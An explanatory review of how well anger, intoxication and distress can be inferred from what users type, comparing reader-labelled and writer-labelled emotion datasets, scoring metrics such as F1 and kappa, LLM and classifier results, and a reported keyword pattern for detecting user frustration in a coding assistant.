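# How reliably anger, intoxication or distress can be inferred from what a user writes

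## What is being inferred, and how a system does it

Inferring a user's state from text means guessing, from typed words and whatever comes with them, whether the person typing is angry, drunk or in distress. People often do this with each other's emails, and AI chat assistants can now attempt it too. Because some assistants can carry out requests as well as answer questions, a wrong guess can do harm, whether the assistant misses a state or infers one that isn't there. A good guess could let it delay an act the user may regret, offer help to someone who needs it, or change its tone. Perlow (2008), in *Gmail Labs*, introduced an earlier form of delay called Mail Goggles, an optional Gmail feature that made users solve a few simple maths problems before sending email late on a weekend night.

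Suppose that at 1:40 on a Saturday morning a user types this to an assistant that has access to their email:

> SEND THE RESIGNATION LETER TO DANA NOW. im so done wiht this place

A message about resigning that contains typing errors, capitals and the phrase "so done" could come from someone furious after a row with a manager, someone several drinks into the evening, or someone in despair who means far more than the job. The writer might also have settled on resigning weeks ago and now be rushing to catch a flight, or might write to everyone in mock-dramatic capitals. Two or three of these could be true at once.

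Surface features such as capitals and typing errors are not enough on their own to identify a writer's emotional state. In *Interpretations of Non-standard Capitalization on Twitter* (2018), Heath showed 23 readers tweets written wholly or largely in capitals, either as posted or with ordinary capitalisation. Capitals raised the happiness ratings of happy tweets from about 68 to 75 on a 100-point scale. They made no significant difference to the angry tweets, which scored about 69 either way, though only four of the thirty tweets counted as angry, so the study could have missed a small effect. According to UT Austin News' *Different Virtual Communication Methods Convey Different Meanings* (2020), experiments by Andrew Brodsky and Hayley Blunden found that typing errors made angry or joyful emails seem more intense, while readers of neutral emails attributed the errors to the writer's low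 intelligence. So readers interpret a typing error according to how they already understand the message.

### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

"Is this user angry?" can mean three things. Felt emotion is what the writer felt while writing. Expressed emotion is what the writer meant the text to convey. Perceived emotion is what someone else takes the text to convey. The resigning user might feel frightened, write something meant to sound furious, and strike Dana as joking.

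Estimates of how often felt and expressed emotions differ depend on how researchers ask. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from the 1,101 people who had written them. Each writer named the emotions they had felt about the event behind the post and, separately, the emotions the post expressed. The main emotion differed in about 10% of posts, and in 13% of the posts that mainly expressed anger. Writers tended to leave out negative emotions they had felt and rarely added ones they had not. The "felt" answers concern the event itself, recalled later, so a writer who had calmed down before posting would also count as a mismatch. The recruiting method probably lowered the mismatch rate, since it asked people for posts about events that had stirred a particular emotion.

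Sarcasm illustrates the gap between expressed and perceived emotion. Justin Kruger and colleagues gave 30 pairs of students a set of statements to pass on, half of them sarcastic and half serious. Vickers, writing for the American Management Association, reports that recipients judged the intent correctly 73% of the time from a voice recording and 56% of the time from email, where guessing would give 50%. The 56% figure is widely cited, but it should be read alongside another experiment from the same paper, quoted by Discover Magazine, in which email readers were right 84% of the time. Overconfidence was the more consistent result. Senders generally had no idea that their readers were misunderstanding them, even when the two knew each other, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*.

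Anger may be especially prone to a gap between what writers feel and what readers infer. *WRIME*, a collection of Japanese social media posts, has emotion labels from each post's writer and from three readers. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) compared the two sets of labels for eight emotions and found that writers and readers differed most on anger.

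First-party labels come from the writer of a text, while third-party labels come from another person or a model judging it. Third-party labels can only record perceived emotion.

### Anger, intoxication and distress

Anger is an emotion, so all three senses apply to it. No one knows better than the angry person whether they feel angry, though they may be unwilling to admit it or slow to notice.

Intoxication is a bodily state and, in principle, the easiest of the three to check. A breath or blood test can measure how much alcohol is in someone's body without relying on anyone's opinion, including the drinker's. An assistant would care about whether the user's judgement is impaired, though, and the amount of alcohol is only a proxy for that. The same amount affects a habitual drinker and a novice differently.

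Distress ranges from being upset about a bad week to being in a suicidal crisis, and someone has to decide where along that range a system should react. Researchers classify distress in different ways. Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026), in *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, used three levels: none, mild, and moderate or worse. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chat models treat delusional and distressed users, scored messages separately for depression, anxiety, suicidal ideation and suicide attempts, among other things. A system could detect sadness well but danger poorly, and a single "distress" score would hide that.

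### From words to a guess

The simplest method uses a list of words associated with a state ("furious", "hate", "sick of"), perhaps with a weight for each. The program adds up the weights of the words it finds, usually adjusts for the length of the text, and reports the state if the total is high enough. Anyone can inspect the list and see why the program flagged a message. But the program can wrongly flag "I'm not angry" because it contains an anger word, and miss any anger in the resignation message because it contains none.

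A trained classifier uses examples instead of a hand-made list. A classifier is a program that assigns a text to a category such as "angry" or "not angry". Its developers gather labelled texts, convert each one into numbers, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. They then test it on texts that were not used in training. Bagdon and colleagues trained on 5,760 of their posts and kept 1,440 for testing. What the classifier is trained to predict depends on where the labels came from. *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (Alvarez-Gonzalez, Kaltenbrunner and Gómez, 2021) used one collection of 58,000 messages labelled by readers and another of 33 million labelled by their writers. A classifier trained on the reader-labelled messages predicts what readers would perceive, and adding more of those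 messages would not change that.

A large language model (LLM) can label messages on request, with no further training. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five LLMs screenshots of social media posts, definitions of 27 emotions, and two further options, "neutral" and "unrecognizable". Because the wording of the request can change the answer, Bagdon and colleagues asked an LLM about every post three times and shuffled the order of the emotions in the prompt. A system can then use the label to shape its reply. The counselling system in *PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) builds a structured psychological profile of the user rather than a single label, tracks what the profile still lacks, and uses that to plan its next question.

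An assistant can also adapt its reply without labelling the user's state. One of the prompts in *Lost in Delusion* tells the assistant to attend to the user's emotional state and any signs of vulnerability, and to respond with care. The assistant then replies without leaving a record of the state it assumed.

Something like an inference nonetheless happens inside the model, and researchers can partly read it. An LLM's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, which it produces at every word or word fragment it processes. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters in each of 171 emotional states. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The result is a pattern for that emotion, such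 as "afraid", and researchers can calculate how strongly it is present in any new text.

These patterns respond to meaning, which a word list cannot do. In the later stages of the model's processing, the pattern for an emotion dropped to near zero when the user wrote that they did *not* feel it. The "terrified" pattern was stronger when a cheerful user reported taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the dose was 1,000 mg, although only one digit differed. Because the user was expressing relief, the researchers interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation. A strong "terrified" pattern therefore does not prove that the model has classed the user as terrified.

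The patterns' strength just before the assistant began to answer also predicted their strength in the answer, with a correlation of 0.87 across eight test messages (1 would be perfect). The correlation was 0.59 when their strength was measured at the end of the user's message instead.

To study how replies change with inferred distress, Star and colleagues cut 472 Reddit posts from people seeking support into fragments and fed them one at a time to two small LLMs. The conversations contained no distress label. Instead, the study used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to estimate the level of user distress represented there. In one model, explanations of facts or skills appeared in 35.8% of replies when estimated distress was "none" and in 8.3% when it was moderate or worse, while referrals to outside help became more common. Explanations also declined in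 the other model.

The size of that drop is somewhat doubtful, because the estimates ran higher than human ratings of the same posts and the 35.8% rests on the few replies in the "none" group. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) gives better evidence that a model's internal representation of a user can change its replies. Its prototype lets people overwrite the chatbot's representation of them, for example by setting their gender to male, and then regenerates the answer to match. It covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not emotions.

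It is less clear how long such an inference lasts. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found the emotion of a user's prompt still detectable in a model's activity hundreds of word fragments into the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues found patterns tied mostly to the current passage, and suggest that the model retrieves the emotion again when it becomes relevant. The two studies used different models and different methods of reading their activity, so both could be right.

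Unlabelled adaptation probably also favours users who make their state obvious. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), systems adapted mainly by mirroring visible emotion and energy. Telling them that a user was introverted or emotionally stable raised their adaptation scores by at most 0.35 on a five-point scale. These are personality traits, not passing states, but if the pattern carries over, a system would adjust less to someone who is quietly desperate than to someone who is shouting.

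### What lies outside the words

Much of the useful evidence about the resignation message is outside its wording. It includes the time of day, the typing rhythm if the app records it, and, most importantly, the user's earlier messages. Those might show that this person always types in capitals, mentioned a second bottle of wine, or has been redrafting the letter since March. Mail Goggles used only the clock and a maths test, and ignored what the email said.

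*I get u* (Pollmann and Roos, 2025) retells a case from earlier research about a staff email telling everyone they would have to work at least two Sundays a month. The email looks bland unless the reader knows that the recipient goes to church on Sundays. Bagdon and colleagues found the same dependence on context on a larger scale. Readers were better at naming the emotion in a post when their guess at the event behind it more closely matched the writer's own account.

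Pollmann and Roos's own results are more encouraging about people who share a context. They asked 171 pairs of friends to rate a real text message from 1 (extremely negative) to 9 (extremely positive). Senders had intended an average of 7.39, and receivers had perceived 7.25. Sixty-one pairs who had exchanged emails at work or in education matched about as well. But similar averages can hide individual misreadings, and the correlation between the two ratings was modest, at 0.33 for texts and 0.38 for emails. Most of the messages were friendly, and this narrow range may have lowered the correlations. The study had no comparison group of strangers, so it doesn't show how much knowing the sender helped. Like a stranger, an assistant with no memory of past conversations lacks that knowledge.

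### Scoring the guesses

Researchers judge a method by comparing its guesses with the ground truth, the labels or measurements they treat as correct. In an invented set of 100 messages, 10 are angry according to the ground truth, so the base rate of anger, meaning how common it is among the messages checked, is 10%. A classifier flags 14 of the messages as angry.

| | Angry (10) | Not angry (90) |
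|---|---|---|
| Flagged (14) | 6 true positives | 8 false positives (false alarms) |
| Not flagged (86) | 4 false negatives (misses) | 82 true negatives |

Most of the usual measures come straight from these four cells:

- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone: 82 of 90, or 91%. The other 9% is the false positive rate.
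- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 6 of 14, or 43%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.50. It stays near the lower of the two, so flagging all 100 messages, which gives perfect recall and 10% precision, earns an F1 of only 0.18.

Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, is 88% here. A program that answered "no" to every message would score 90%, because 90 of the 100 messages are calm, but it would find none of the angry ones. When a state is rare, high accuracy alone is almost no evidence that a classifier can detect it.

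Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. The formula is $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept its own rate of saying "angry" but applied the label at random. For the classifier, $p_e$ is 0.14 × 0.10 + 0.86 × 0.90, or 0.788, and kappa is 0.43. For the program that always answers "no", $p_o$ and $p_e$ are both 0.90 and kappa is zero. Researchers also use kappa to measure how well two human labellers agree.

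Most classifiers produce a score, and their developers choose a threshold above which the program treats the state as present. Raising the threshold usually reduces false alarms but increases misses. With a stricter threshold, the same classifier might flag only 5 messages, 4 of them correctly, which would raise precision to 80% and lower recall to 40%. Precision also depends on the base rate. If anger were rarer among the messages, the same recall and specificity would result in lower precision.

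The meaning of all these figures depends on what the ground-truth labels recorded. If outside readers picked out the 10 angry messages, a recall of 60% refers to perceived anger. If the writers picked them out, its meaning depends on the question they were asked. Li and colleagues asked writers which emotions their posts expressed, so their scores don't establish what the writers felt, even though the writers supplied the labels.

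## Anger and other emotions scored against outside readers

The best-known tests of anger detection use outside readers' labels as ground truth, largely because these are easier to collect. Researchers can copy thousands of public comments and pay people to label them, but they would have to find the writers before asking them what they felt.

### How readers' votes become a label

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) introduced a set of labelled texts that researchers still use to test emotion-detection systems. It contains 58,009 English Reddit comments, each with at most 30 words and punctuation marks. Three readers from a pool of 82 saw each comment without its author or forum. Each reader chose one or more emotions that the writer seemed to express from a list of 27, or else chose "neutral". If no two readers agreed on any label, two more people read the comment.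 Before training a model, the researchers removed every label that only one reader had chosen.

Suppose three readers see the resignation message ("im so done wiht this place"). One ticks anger, another ticks anger and sadness, and the last ticks annoyance. The merged label is anger. A system that outputs "annoyance" is then marked wrong twice, once for missing anger and once for a false alarm, although one of the three readers also chose annoyance.

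Split votes like this are normal. At least two readers agreed on a label for 94% of the GoEmotions comments, but at least three agreed for only 31%. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* that all of a comment's readers chose the same emotion for just 13.6% of comments. Cohen's kappa between two randomly chosen readers was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.31 for anger and 0.19 for annoyance. The instructions defined anger as a strong feeling of displeasure or antagonism and annoyance as mild anger, so some of these readers may have disagreed only about how strong the feeling was.

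About 7% of the comments had no label left after the merging, and Demszky and colleagues left them out of both training and testing. The published scores therefore don't cover many of the comments that people found hardest to agree on.

*BRIGHTER* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection, uses more readers and a different rule. It contains texts in 28 languages, including 5,651 in English, some of them personal stories from Reddit. Between 5 and 30 readers rated each English text from 0 to 3 for each emotion. A text counts as angry if at least two readers gave it 1 or more for anger and the average rating is above 0.5. With five readers, a text counts as angry even if three saw no anger and the other two gave it 1 and 2, since the average is 0.6.

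BRIGHTER also defines anger more broadly than GoEmotions does. Its definition includes frustration and irritation, and its guidelines give "Why is the internet so slow today?!" as an example. A GoEmotions reader would more naturally call that annoyance, so F1 scores for anger on the two collections are not directly comparable.

### Errors in the labels

Some labels are mistakes. Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, took 1,000 random GoEmotions comments and asked its own workers whether the original label was reasonably accurate. They judged 308 of the labels badly wrong (The Next Web, July 2022). One of the mislabelled comments was "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO", a cheer that had a negative label.

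The 31% figure could be too high or too low. Surge AI had a commercial reason to find fault, and its workers were outside readers too, so the figure includes comments on which two panels would disagree as well as real mistakes. But the workers were checking existing labels instead of choosing their own, and people may accept a label that looks plausible. Even if the true rate of serious errors were half as high, it would be large compared with the gaps of a few points that often separate one system from another.

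Errors in test labels can also lower the score of a system that correctly recognises the cheer as joyful and raise the score of one that treats every swear word as hostile. If the readers regularly made the same mistake, a classifier trained on their labels can learn it and then score well by repeating it.

In BRIGHTER, Muhammad and colleagues checked whether a second panel would give the same answer. They repeatedly split each text's ratings at random into two halves and compared the results, which matched more than 60% of the time. This suggests that the labels are fairly repeatable, but it can't rule out a mistake that most readers share.

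### How well systems match the readers

The first GoEmotions classifier is now mainly of historical interest. Demszky and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model from Google, and reached an F1 of 0.47 for anger and 0.34 for annoyance, against 0.86 for gratitude. Recall for anger was 0.66 and precision 0.36, so readers had not labelled anger in nearly two in three of the texts that the classifier marked as angry. When the researchers merged anger, annoyance and disapproval into one category, and grouped the other emotions similarly, F1 for anger rose to 0.57.

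Later systems have done better on newer data. In 2025, SemEval, a regular series of language-processing contests, used the BRIGHTER texts. For each English text, a system had to decide which of anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise readers had perceived. According to *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025), the two best English entries averaged an F1 of 0.823 over the five emotions. The organisers' classifier, a trained version of RoBERTa, BERT's successor, averaged 0.708.

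Anger is probably harder to detect than that average suggests. *Enhancing Multi-label Emotion Prediction through Rule-based Voting with LLM and BERT Variants* describes a system that combined several models' votes and averaged 0.804 on the same English test, with an F1 of 0.870 for fear but only 0.746 for anger. *Unraveling Emotions with Pre-Trained Models* (2025) reports that models often confused anger with sadness, which matters if an assistant would soothe an angry user but offer help to a sad one.

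In 2025, training a model on emotion labels still improved scores a fair amount over prompting an LLM. The winning SemEval team combined five LLMs, two of which it had trained further on emotion labels, and *NYCU-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) reports an almost identical score from three smaller LLMs, all trained further. In BRIGHTER's English tests, the best of five openly available LLMs averaged an F1 of 0.656 when the prompt contained eight labelled examples, while the best trained classifier, a far smaller model, averaged 0.708. The prompt's wording mattered nearly as much. Across three versions of the same request, the F1 scores of four of the LLMs varied by 0.04 to 0.08.

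By late 2026, training a classifier on a dataset's own labelled examples gave less of an advantage on most datasets. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to choose between joy, sadness, anger and fear, with no labelled examples and reasoning switched off. Across ten datasets in five languages, it scored on average about one point below a classifier trained on each dataset, though the true gap could be four or five points. Rewording the prompt typically changed its score by only about one point.

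GoEmotions was the main exception. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.62 for anger on it, and the trained classifiers scored 0.77. GoEmotions had by far the most training data, 24,802 comments after filtering, so the classifiers had more chance to learn what its readers counted as anger. They could also learn those readers' habits and regular mistakes, which a prompted model has no access to. Some of the 15-point gap may therefore come from matching these particular readers more closely rather than from recognizing anger better.

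However, prompted models have their own biases. Inoshita and colleagues collected labels from four LLMs for 2,000 GoEmotions comments and compared them with the readers' votes. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B overused "annoyance" by about ten percentage points and "disapproval" by 16 to 27, and they underused "neutral". The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, overused "neutral" instead. The researchers deliberately included many comments that had divided the readers, so the excess may be smaller on ordinary comments. An assistant with the first three models' bias would treat some calm users as irritated.

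A developer who has no labelled messages from an assistant's own users has two realistic options, which are to prompt a model or to use a classifier trained on other texts. Over all the datasets and emotions, prompting GPT-6 Luna beat classifiers trained on other datasets by about 9 to 15 points. For anger on GoEmotions, those classifiers averaged 0.54 or 0.64, depending on the starting model.

| Source | Texts and categories | System | F1 for anger |
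|---|---|---|---|
| Demszky and colleagues | GoEmotions, 27 emotions and neutral | Trained on GoEmotions | 0.47 |
| Demszky and colleagues | GoEmotions, six broad emotions and neutral | Trained on GoEmotions | 0.57 |
| Piccolo and colleagues | GoEmotions, four emotions, no neutral | Trained on GoEmotions | 0.77 |
| Piccolo and colleagues | GoEmotions, four emotions, no neutral | GPT-6 Luna, prompted | 0.62 |
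| Piccolo and colleagues | GoEmotions, four emotions, no neutral | Trained on other datasets | 0.54 to 0.64 |
| *Enhancing Multi-label Emotion Prediction through Rule-based Voting with LLM and BERT Variants* | BRIGHTER English, five emotions | Several models voting | 0.75 |

Much of the apparent jump from 0.57 to 0.77 probably comes from an easier test. Piccolo and colleagues removed neutral comments, as well as those expressing surprise, disgust or more than one of the four remaining emotions. Neutral messages presumably make up the majority of most conversations with an assistant, and they would produce many of the false alarms. The test also counts disapproval as anger, and the words most closely tied to disapproval in GoEmotions include "disagree" and "nope". A user who rejects a suggested edit with "nope" is probably not angry.

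*Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) separately tested whether models recognise that an emotion is absent. For anger, the best trained model did only slightly better at this than the best untrained one, with an F1 of 0.892 compared with 0.886. Training helped much more with judging how strong the anger was. The best untrained model scored 69 for agreement with the reference ratings and the best trained one scored 80, where 100 is perfect.

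### Cues for anger, and what defeats them

The words most closely tied to anger in GoEmotions were mostly what one would expect. The top five were "fuck", "hate", "fucking", "angry" and "dare". For annoyance, they were "annoying", "stupid", "fucking", "shit" and "dumb".

In BRIGHTER's sample texts, "Either way that idiot is gone" counts as angry because of the insult, but readers also perceived anger in texts with no hostile words, such as a complaint about legroom in a car and "Seriously... did I really just shut my finger in the car door". Punctuation can contribute, as the "?!" does in the guidelines' question about slow internet. Capitals are probably a weaker cue than people assume, as Heath's experiment suggested.

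Each of these cues can appear when the writer isn't angry. The writer may be celebrating, as in the cheer that GoEmotions labelled negative, or insulting a friend affectionately: "you absolute idiot, of course I'll be there at eight". (The user examples here are invented.) A user may also be quoting someone else, for instance by pasting in a customer's message that reads "your company is a disgrace" and asking for help with a polite answer. A novelist may ask for a more frightening threat for chapter nine. All of these contain hostile words, so a word counter would flag them.

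Human labelling can blur the same distinction. BRIGHTER is meant to record the emotion that most people think the speaker felt, but its guidelines illustrate "high anger" with a sentence about a man who knocks on a door and is killed by a shotgun blast fired through it. Any anger there most naturally belongs to the shooter, and nothing in the sentence suggests that the narrator is angry. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to detect angry events as well as angry writers, which could be a nuisance for people who use an assistant to write crime fiction or summarise court reports.

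Another difficulty is that an anger label records only that anger is present, not whom it is aimed at. BRIGHTER's readers gave a moderate anger rating to "And..at his funeral, they fired him!" The writer may well have been angry, but with an employer and on someone else's behalf. An assistant that responded to the label by apologising for its own performance would badly misunderstand the message.

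Users can also express anger without angry words. Sarcasm turns praise into complaint, as in "Lovely, it's deleted my thesis again." Cold politeness removes even the exaggeration, as in "Thank you for your fourth identical reply. I look forward to the fifth." A reader would notice the anger there only by picturing the three earlier replies. Readers struggle with such texts too. Inoshita and colleagues describe how a sarcastic comment might strike one reader as amused, another as annoyed and a third as neutral. Under the GoEmotions rule, that comment would go to two more readers.

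Inoshita and colleagues also tested whether LLMs identify an emotion more easily when the text uses direct vocabulary for it. They scored each of the 28 categories by how closely its texts resembled the emotion's name and how often those texts contained words from a standard emotion list. LLMs and readers tended to agree more on categories with higher scores (correlation 0.51). LLMs thus depend less on a fixed list than a keyword counter does, but they still tend to do better when the writer more or less names the emotion.

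The F1 scores above are averages over all kinds of text. If cold politeness is rare in a test set, a system could miss nearly all of it and still score 0.75 for anger.

### Frustration with an assistant

When people get angry while using an assistant, the assistant is often the cause, so its makers have a reason to want to know. At least one product has looked for anger with a keyword list. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its coding assistant. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reported that part of the code appeared to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration.

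Toji OpenClaw printed the search pattern in *Claude Knows When You're Mad*. It is a regular expression, which tells a program what strings of characters to look for. It matches abbreviations such as "wtf" and "ffs", some swear words and insults, the words "horrible" and "awful", and a few phrases, including "so frustrating", "this sucks" and "damn it". The check costs almost nothing to run, whereas asking an LLM about every message would add expense and delay.

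The pattern's errors are easy to find by reading it. The two GoEmotions lists above contain nine different words, and only one of them, "shit", matches the pattern by itself. The pattern matches "This is so frustrating" but not "I'm frustrated" or "that's the third time you've deleted my tests". It also matches "the old layout looked awful, thanks for fixing it".

How much these errors matter depends on what Anthropic did with the matches. Futurism described the code as tracking how often users swear, while an article on longform.social noted that the leak didn't reveal the code's purpose. One of the two possibilities the article suggested is that Anthropic was monitoring how its models and features were performing. A crude pattern can be good enough for that. If frustrated users swear at a fairly steady rate, a jump in matches after an update would suggest that more users are frustrated,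 even if the pattern misses most of them.

A match may instead have changed Claude's behaviour, perhaps by making it more apologetic. In that case the errors don't average out, because each false alarm alters the reply to a particular person and each miss leaves someone's frustration unaddressed. Muhammad and colleagues give a similar warning about systems built on BRIGHTER, which they say may be unreliable for individual texts. They advise against using such systems for critical decisions about people without expert supervision.

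Replacing the keywords with a classifier that scores well on GoEmotions would solve only part of the problem. Frustration with an assistant often builds over several turns. Sending the same instruction for the third time, in the same neutral words, is a fairly clear sign of it. Readers who label one comment at a time don't see the repetition, so a classifier trained on their labels can't learn to recognize it.

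### When readers are the right judges

A high score on these benchmarks shows that a system agrees with a panel of readers, which is sometimes what an assistant needs. If a user asks whether an email to Dana sounds angry, they want to know how Dana will take it, so their actual mood doesn't matter. A system that predicts readers' judgments well can give a useful answer, especially if Dana would read the email much as the panel would.

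Whether to hold the email until morning because the user is furious depends on what the user actually feels, and the same score is much weaker evidence of that. If readers take cold politeness for calm, their merged label is "not angry", and a system that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Muhammad and colleagues state that BRIGHTER doesn't record speakers' true emotions, and that nobody can establish these with certainty from a short text. Scores can be low when the target is the emotion that writers themselves disclosed. In *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025), no model exceeded 0.4 accuracy without examples or further training.

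## Emotions scored against what the writers themselves report

A few researchers have scored readers and models against the writers' own reports. Agreement is usually lower than among outside readers. How much lower depends on what the researchers asked, how soon after the writing they asked, and whether they wanted a specific emotion or only a good or bad mood.

### Recovering a writer's own labels

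Li and colleagues compared people and LLMs on the same posts. They recruited 123 social media users in the United States, who uploaded screenshots of 729 of their own posts. The writers selected every emotion that each post expressed from the 27 GoEmotions categories and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of those traits. Five LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post. Within each group of labellers, a label counted if the majority chose it.

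| Labelled by | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 with seven broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who shared the writer's traits | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Readers who differed | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| LLMs | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Writers ticked relief on about 17 posts and joy on about 128, but the two count equally in these figures, which are averages over the emotions.

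The LLMs' lead came from recall. They assigned more labels than anyone else, marking joy on 33% of posts when the writers marked it on 18%. Their precision was no worse than the human readers', so the extra labels weren't just guesses. But they called only 1% of posts neutral, while the writers called 6% neutral. An assistant that labeled posts the same way would attribute emotions to some users who report none.

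Li and colleagues name anger, love and sadness as emotions on which both people and LLMs came relatively close to the writers' own reports. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 across the emotions, so it was at most 0.45 for anger. Writers ticked anger on 7.0% of posts (about 51), and the LLMs ticked it on 9.7% (about 71). At best, then, the LLMs found about 30 of the 51 angry posts and wrongly marked about 41 others as angry.

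The readers who labelled each post were unanimous about anger on 76% of posts but about annoyance on only 60%, and in many of these cases they must have been agreeing that the emotion was absent. The LLMs, however, agreed with each other more on annoyance than on almost any other emotion. This is weak evidence that the writers were annoyed, because LLMs can share a bias, and Inoshita and colleagues found that three of the four they tested overused this label.

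Outsiders did best when the writer more or less named the feeling, with words like "happy" or "thank you", and badly when the post had few such cues or depended on context they lacked. In one post, the writer described feeling emotionally numb, picking fights in PC games and having few people to talk to apart from a therapist. The writer ticked embarrassment and sadness, but the outside label was approval. The post opens by mentioning the need to stay busy, which may have misled people. An assistant that made the same mistake might praise a lonely user for keeping busy.

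### How much the test itself lowered the scores

With 28 labels, a near miss such as "excitement" for "joy" counts as two errors, as it would on GoEmotions. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with seven broad groups, and F1 rose by 0.14 to 0.17. For readers who differed from the writer, the median F1 per post rose from 0.00 to 0.67. With the full list, these readers' majority labels had matched none of the writer's on at least half of the posts.

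So a large part of the disagreement was between similar emotions. But broad groups are also easier to match by luck, which accounts for some of the improvement. The joy group alone combines eight labels. The regrouping is also of limited use for detecting anger, because its anger group includes disgust, annoyance and, as in Piccolo and colleagues' test, disapproval.

Other parts of the design probably lowered the scores too. Majority voting removed any label that only one of three readers had ticked, even if it was right. Many posts were Reddit comments without their threads, whereas an assistant normally has the conversation so far. The LLMs are also more than two years old, and newer ones may do better.

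Some features of the study probably raised the scores. Writers reported the emotion each post expressed, which should match the wording more closely than the emotion they felt. Over half of the posts included images, and a photograph can reveal a mood that a typed request would not. Writers also chose which posts to hand over, and some may have held back the ones they wrote in a rage. People write social media posts for an audience, while someone telling an assistant to move a meeting has no particular reason to make their mood clear.

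The posts were between a day and a year old, and this delay could have lowered or raised agreement. A writer who has forgotten the occasion may label the post wrongly, which would lower agreement, but one who rereads an old post may infer the emotion from the words, as an outsider would, which would raise it. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) reports figures from recorded speech that fit the second possibility. Speakers who watched their own recordings before rating how positive or negative they had felt agreed with outside raters at 0.78, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Speakers who rated themselves straight after talking agreed with outside raters at 0.35. The rewatched recordings were of acted conversations and the others were not, so acting may explain some of the gap.

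The F1 of 0.40 probably understates how well a current model could identify the broad emotion a writer meant to express. It is poor evidence of how well or how poorly a model could identify the emotion the writer felt.

### Annoyance that reads as neutral

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, studied a situation much closer to using an assistant. Their 179 Dutch-speaking participants each played a customer in 12 typed chats about flights, online orders, travel bookings or telecoms. The researchers told them they were talking to chatbots, but student workers typed the replies, with instructions to steer each chat towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. To annoy a customer, the workers could misunderstand, refuse to help or be sarcastic.

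After the last chat, participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first chat. Three outside readers labelled one chat per participant, 838 messages in all. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.61 among the readers and 0.21 between readers and participants.

For each emotion, Labat and colleagues also calculated the overlap between participants' and readers' labels, which is the number of messages that both groups gave the label divided by the number that either group gave it. The overlap was 23% for anger and 15% for annoyance. They found a 12% overlap between messages that participants called annoyed and messages that readers called neutral.

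That 12% is more serious than it looks, because each reader marked far more messages as neutral (about 406 on average) than as annoyed (about 63). If participants called 100 messages annoyed, the overlaps imply that a typical reader took about 53 of them for neutral and recognised about 22 as annoyed. The exact split depends on the assumed 100, but with any number, a typical reader would take more of the annoyed messages for neutral than recognise them as annoyed.

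Readers made the opposite error with gratitude. Of the messages that the writer or the reader labelled as grateful, 56% got that label only from the reader. Readers may have relied on wording such as "thank you", which people also type out of habit.

The study probably exaggerates how much the participants and the readers disagree. Participants had no training in the labels and had sat through eleven more chats, about an hour and a half in total, before using them. Two of the readers had earlier played the chatbot and the third was the lead researcher, so they may have agreed with each other unusually often. The participants' problems were also invented, and a customer who has really lost a booking might be angrier and show it more clearly.

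Some annoyed writers may think they have already made their annoyance clear, like the overconfident email senders in Justin Kruger and colleagues' *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005). Anger and sadness were about as hard to convey as sarcasm, according to thoughtcrumbs' *Emoticons in JPSP ;)* (2006), a blog summary of the paper. Friends interpreted the messages no better than strangers did, which is a reason to doubt that long acquaintance alone would help an assistant understand a user's tone.

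Kruger and colleagues' explanation is that writers "hear" the intended tone as they type and find it difficult to imagine the message without it. They tested this with a joke that participants sent by email. According to The Psychologist, participants who had first watched a video of someone performing the joke were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipients would find it. The video didn't change the text, so the extra confidence must have come from what the senders had in their heads.

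A low score against writers' own labels may mean that the text didn't express the emotion. If so, even a better reader wouldn't find it, and the assistant would need other evidence, such as the user's earlier messages, or would have to ask.

### Good and bad moods are easier than anger

Researchers often describe a mood with two numbers instead of a named emotion. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the mood is, and activation, also called arousal, is how calm or worked up the person feels. Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, and much of the difference between them is in activation.

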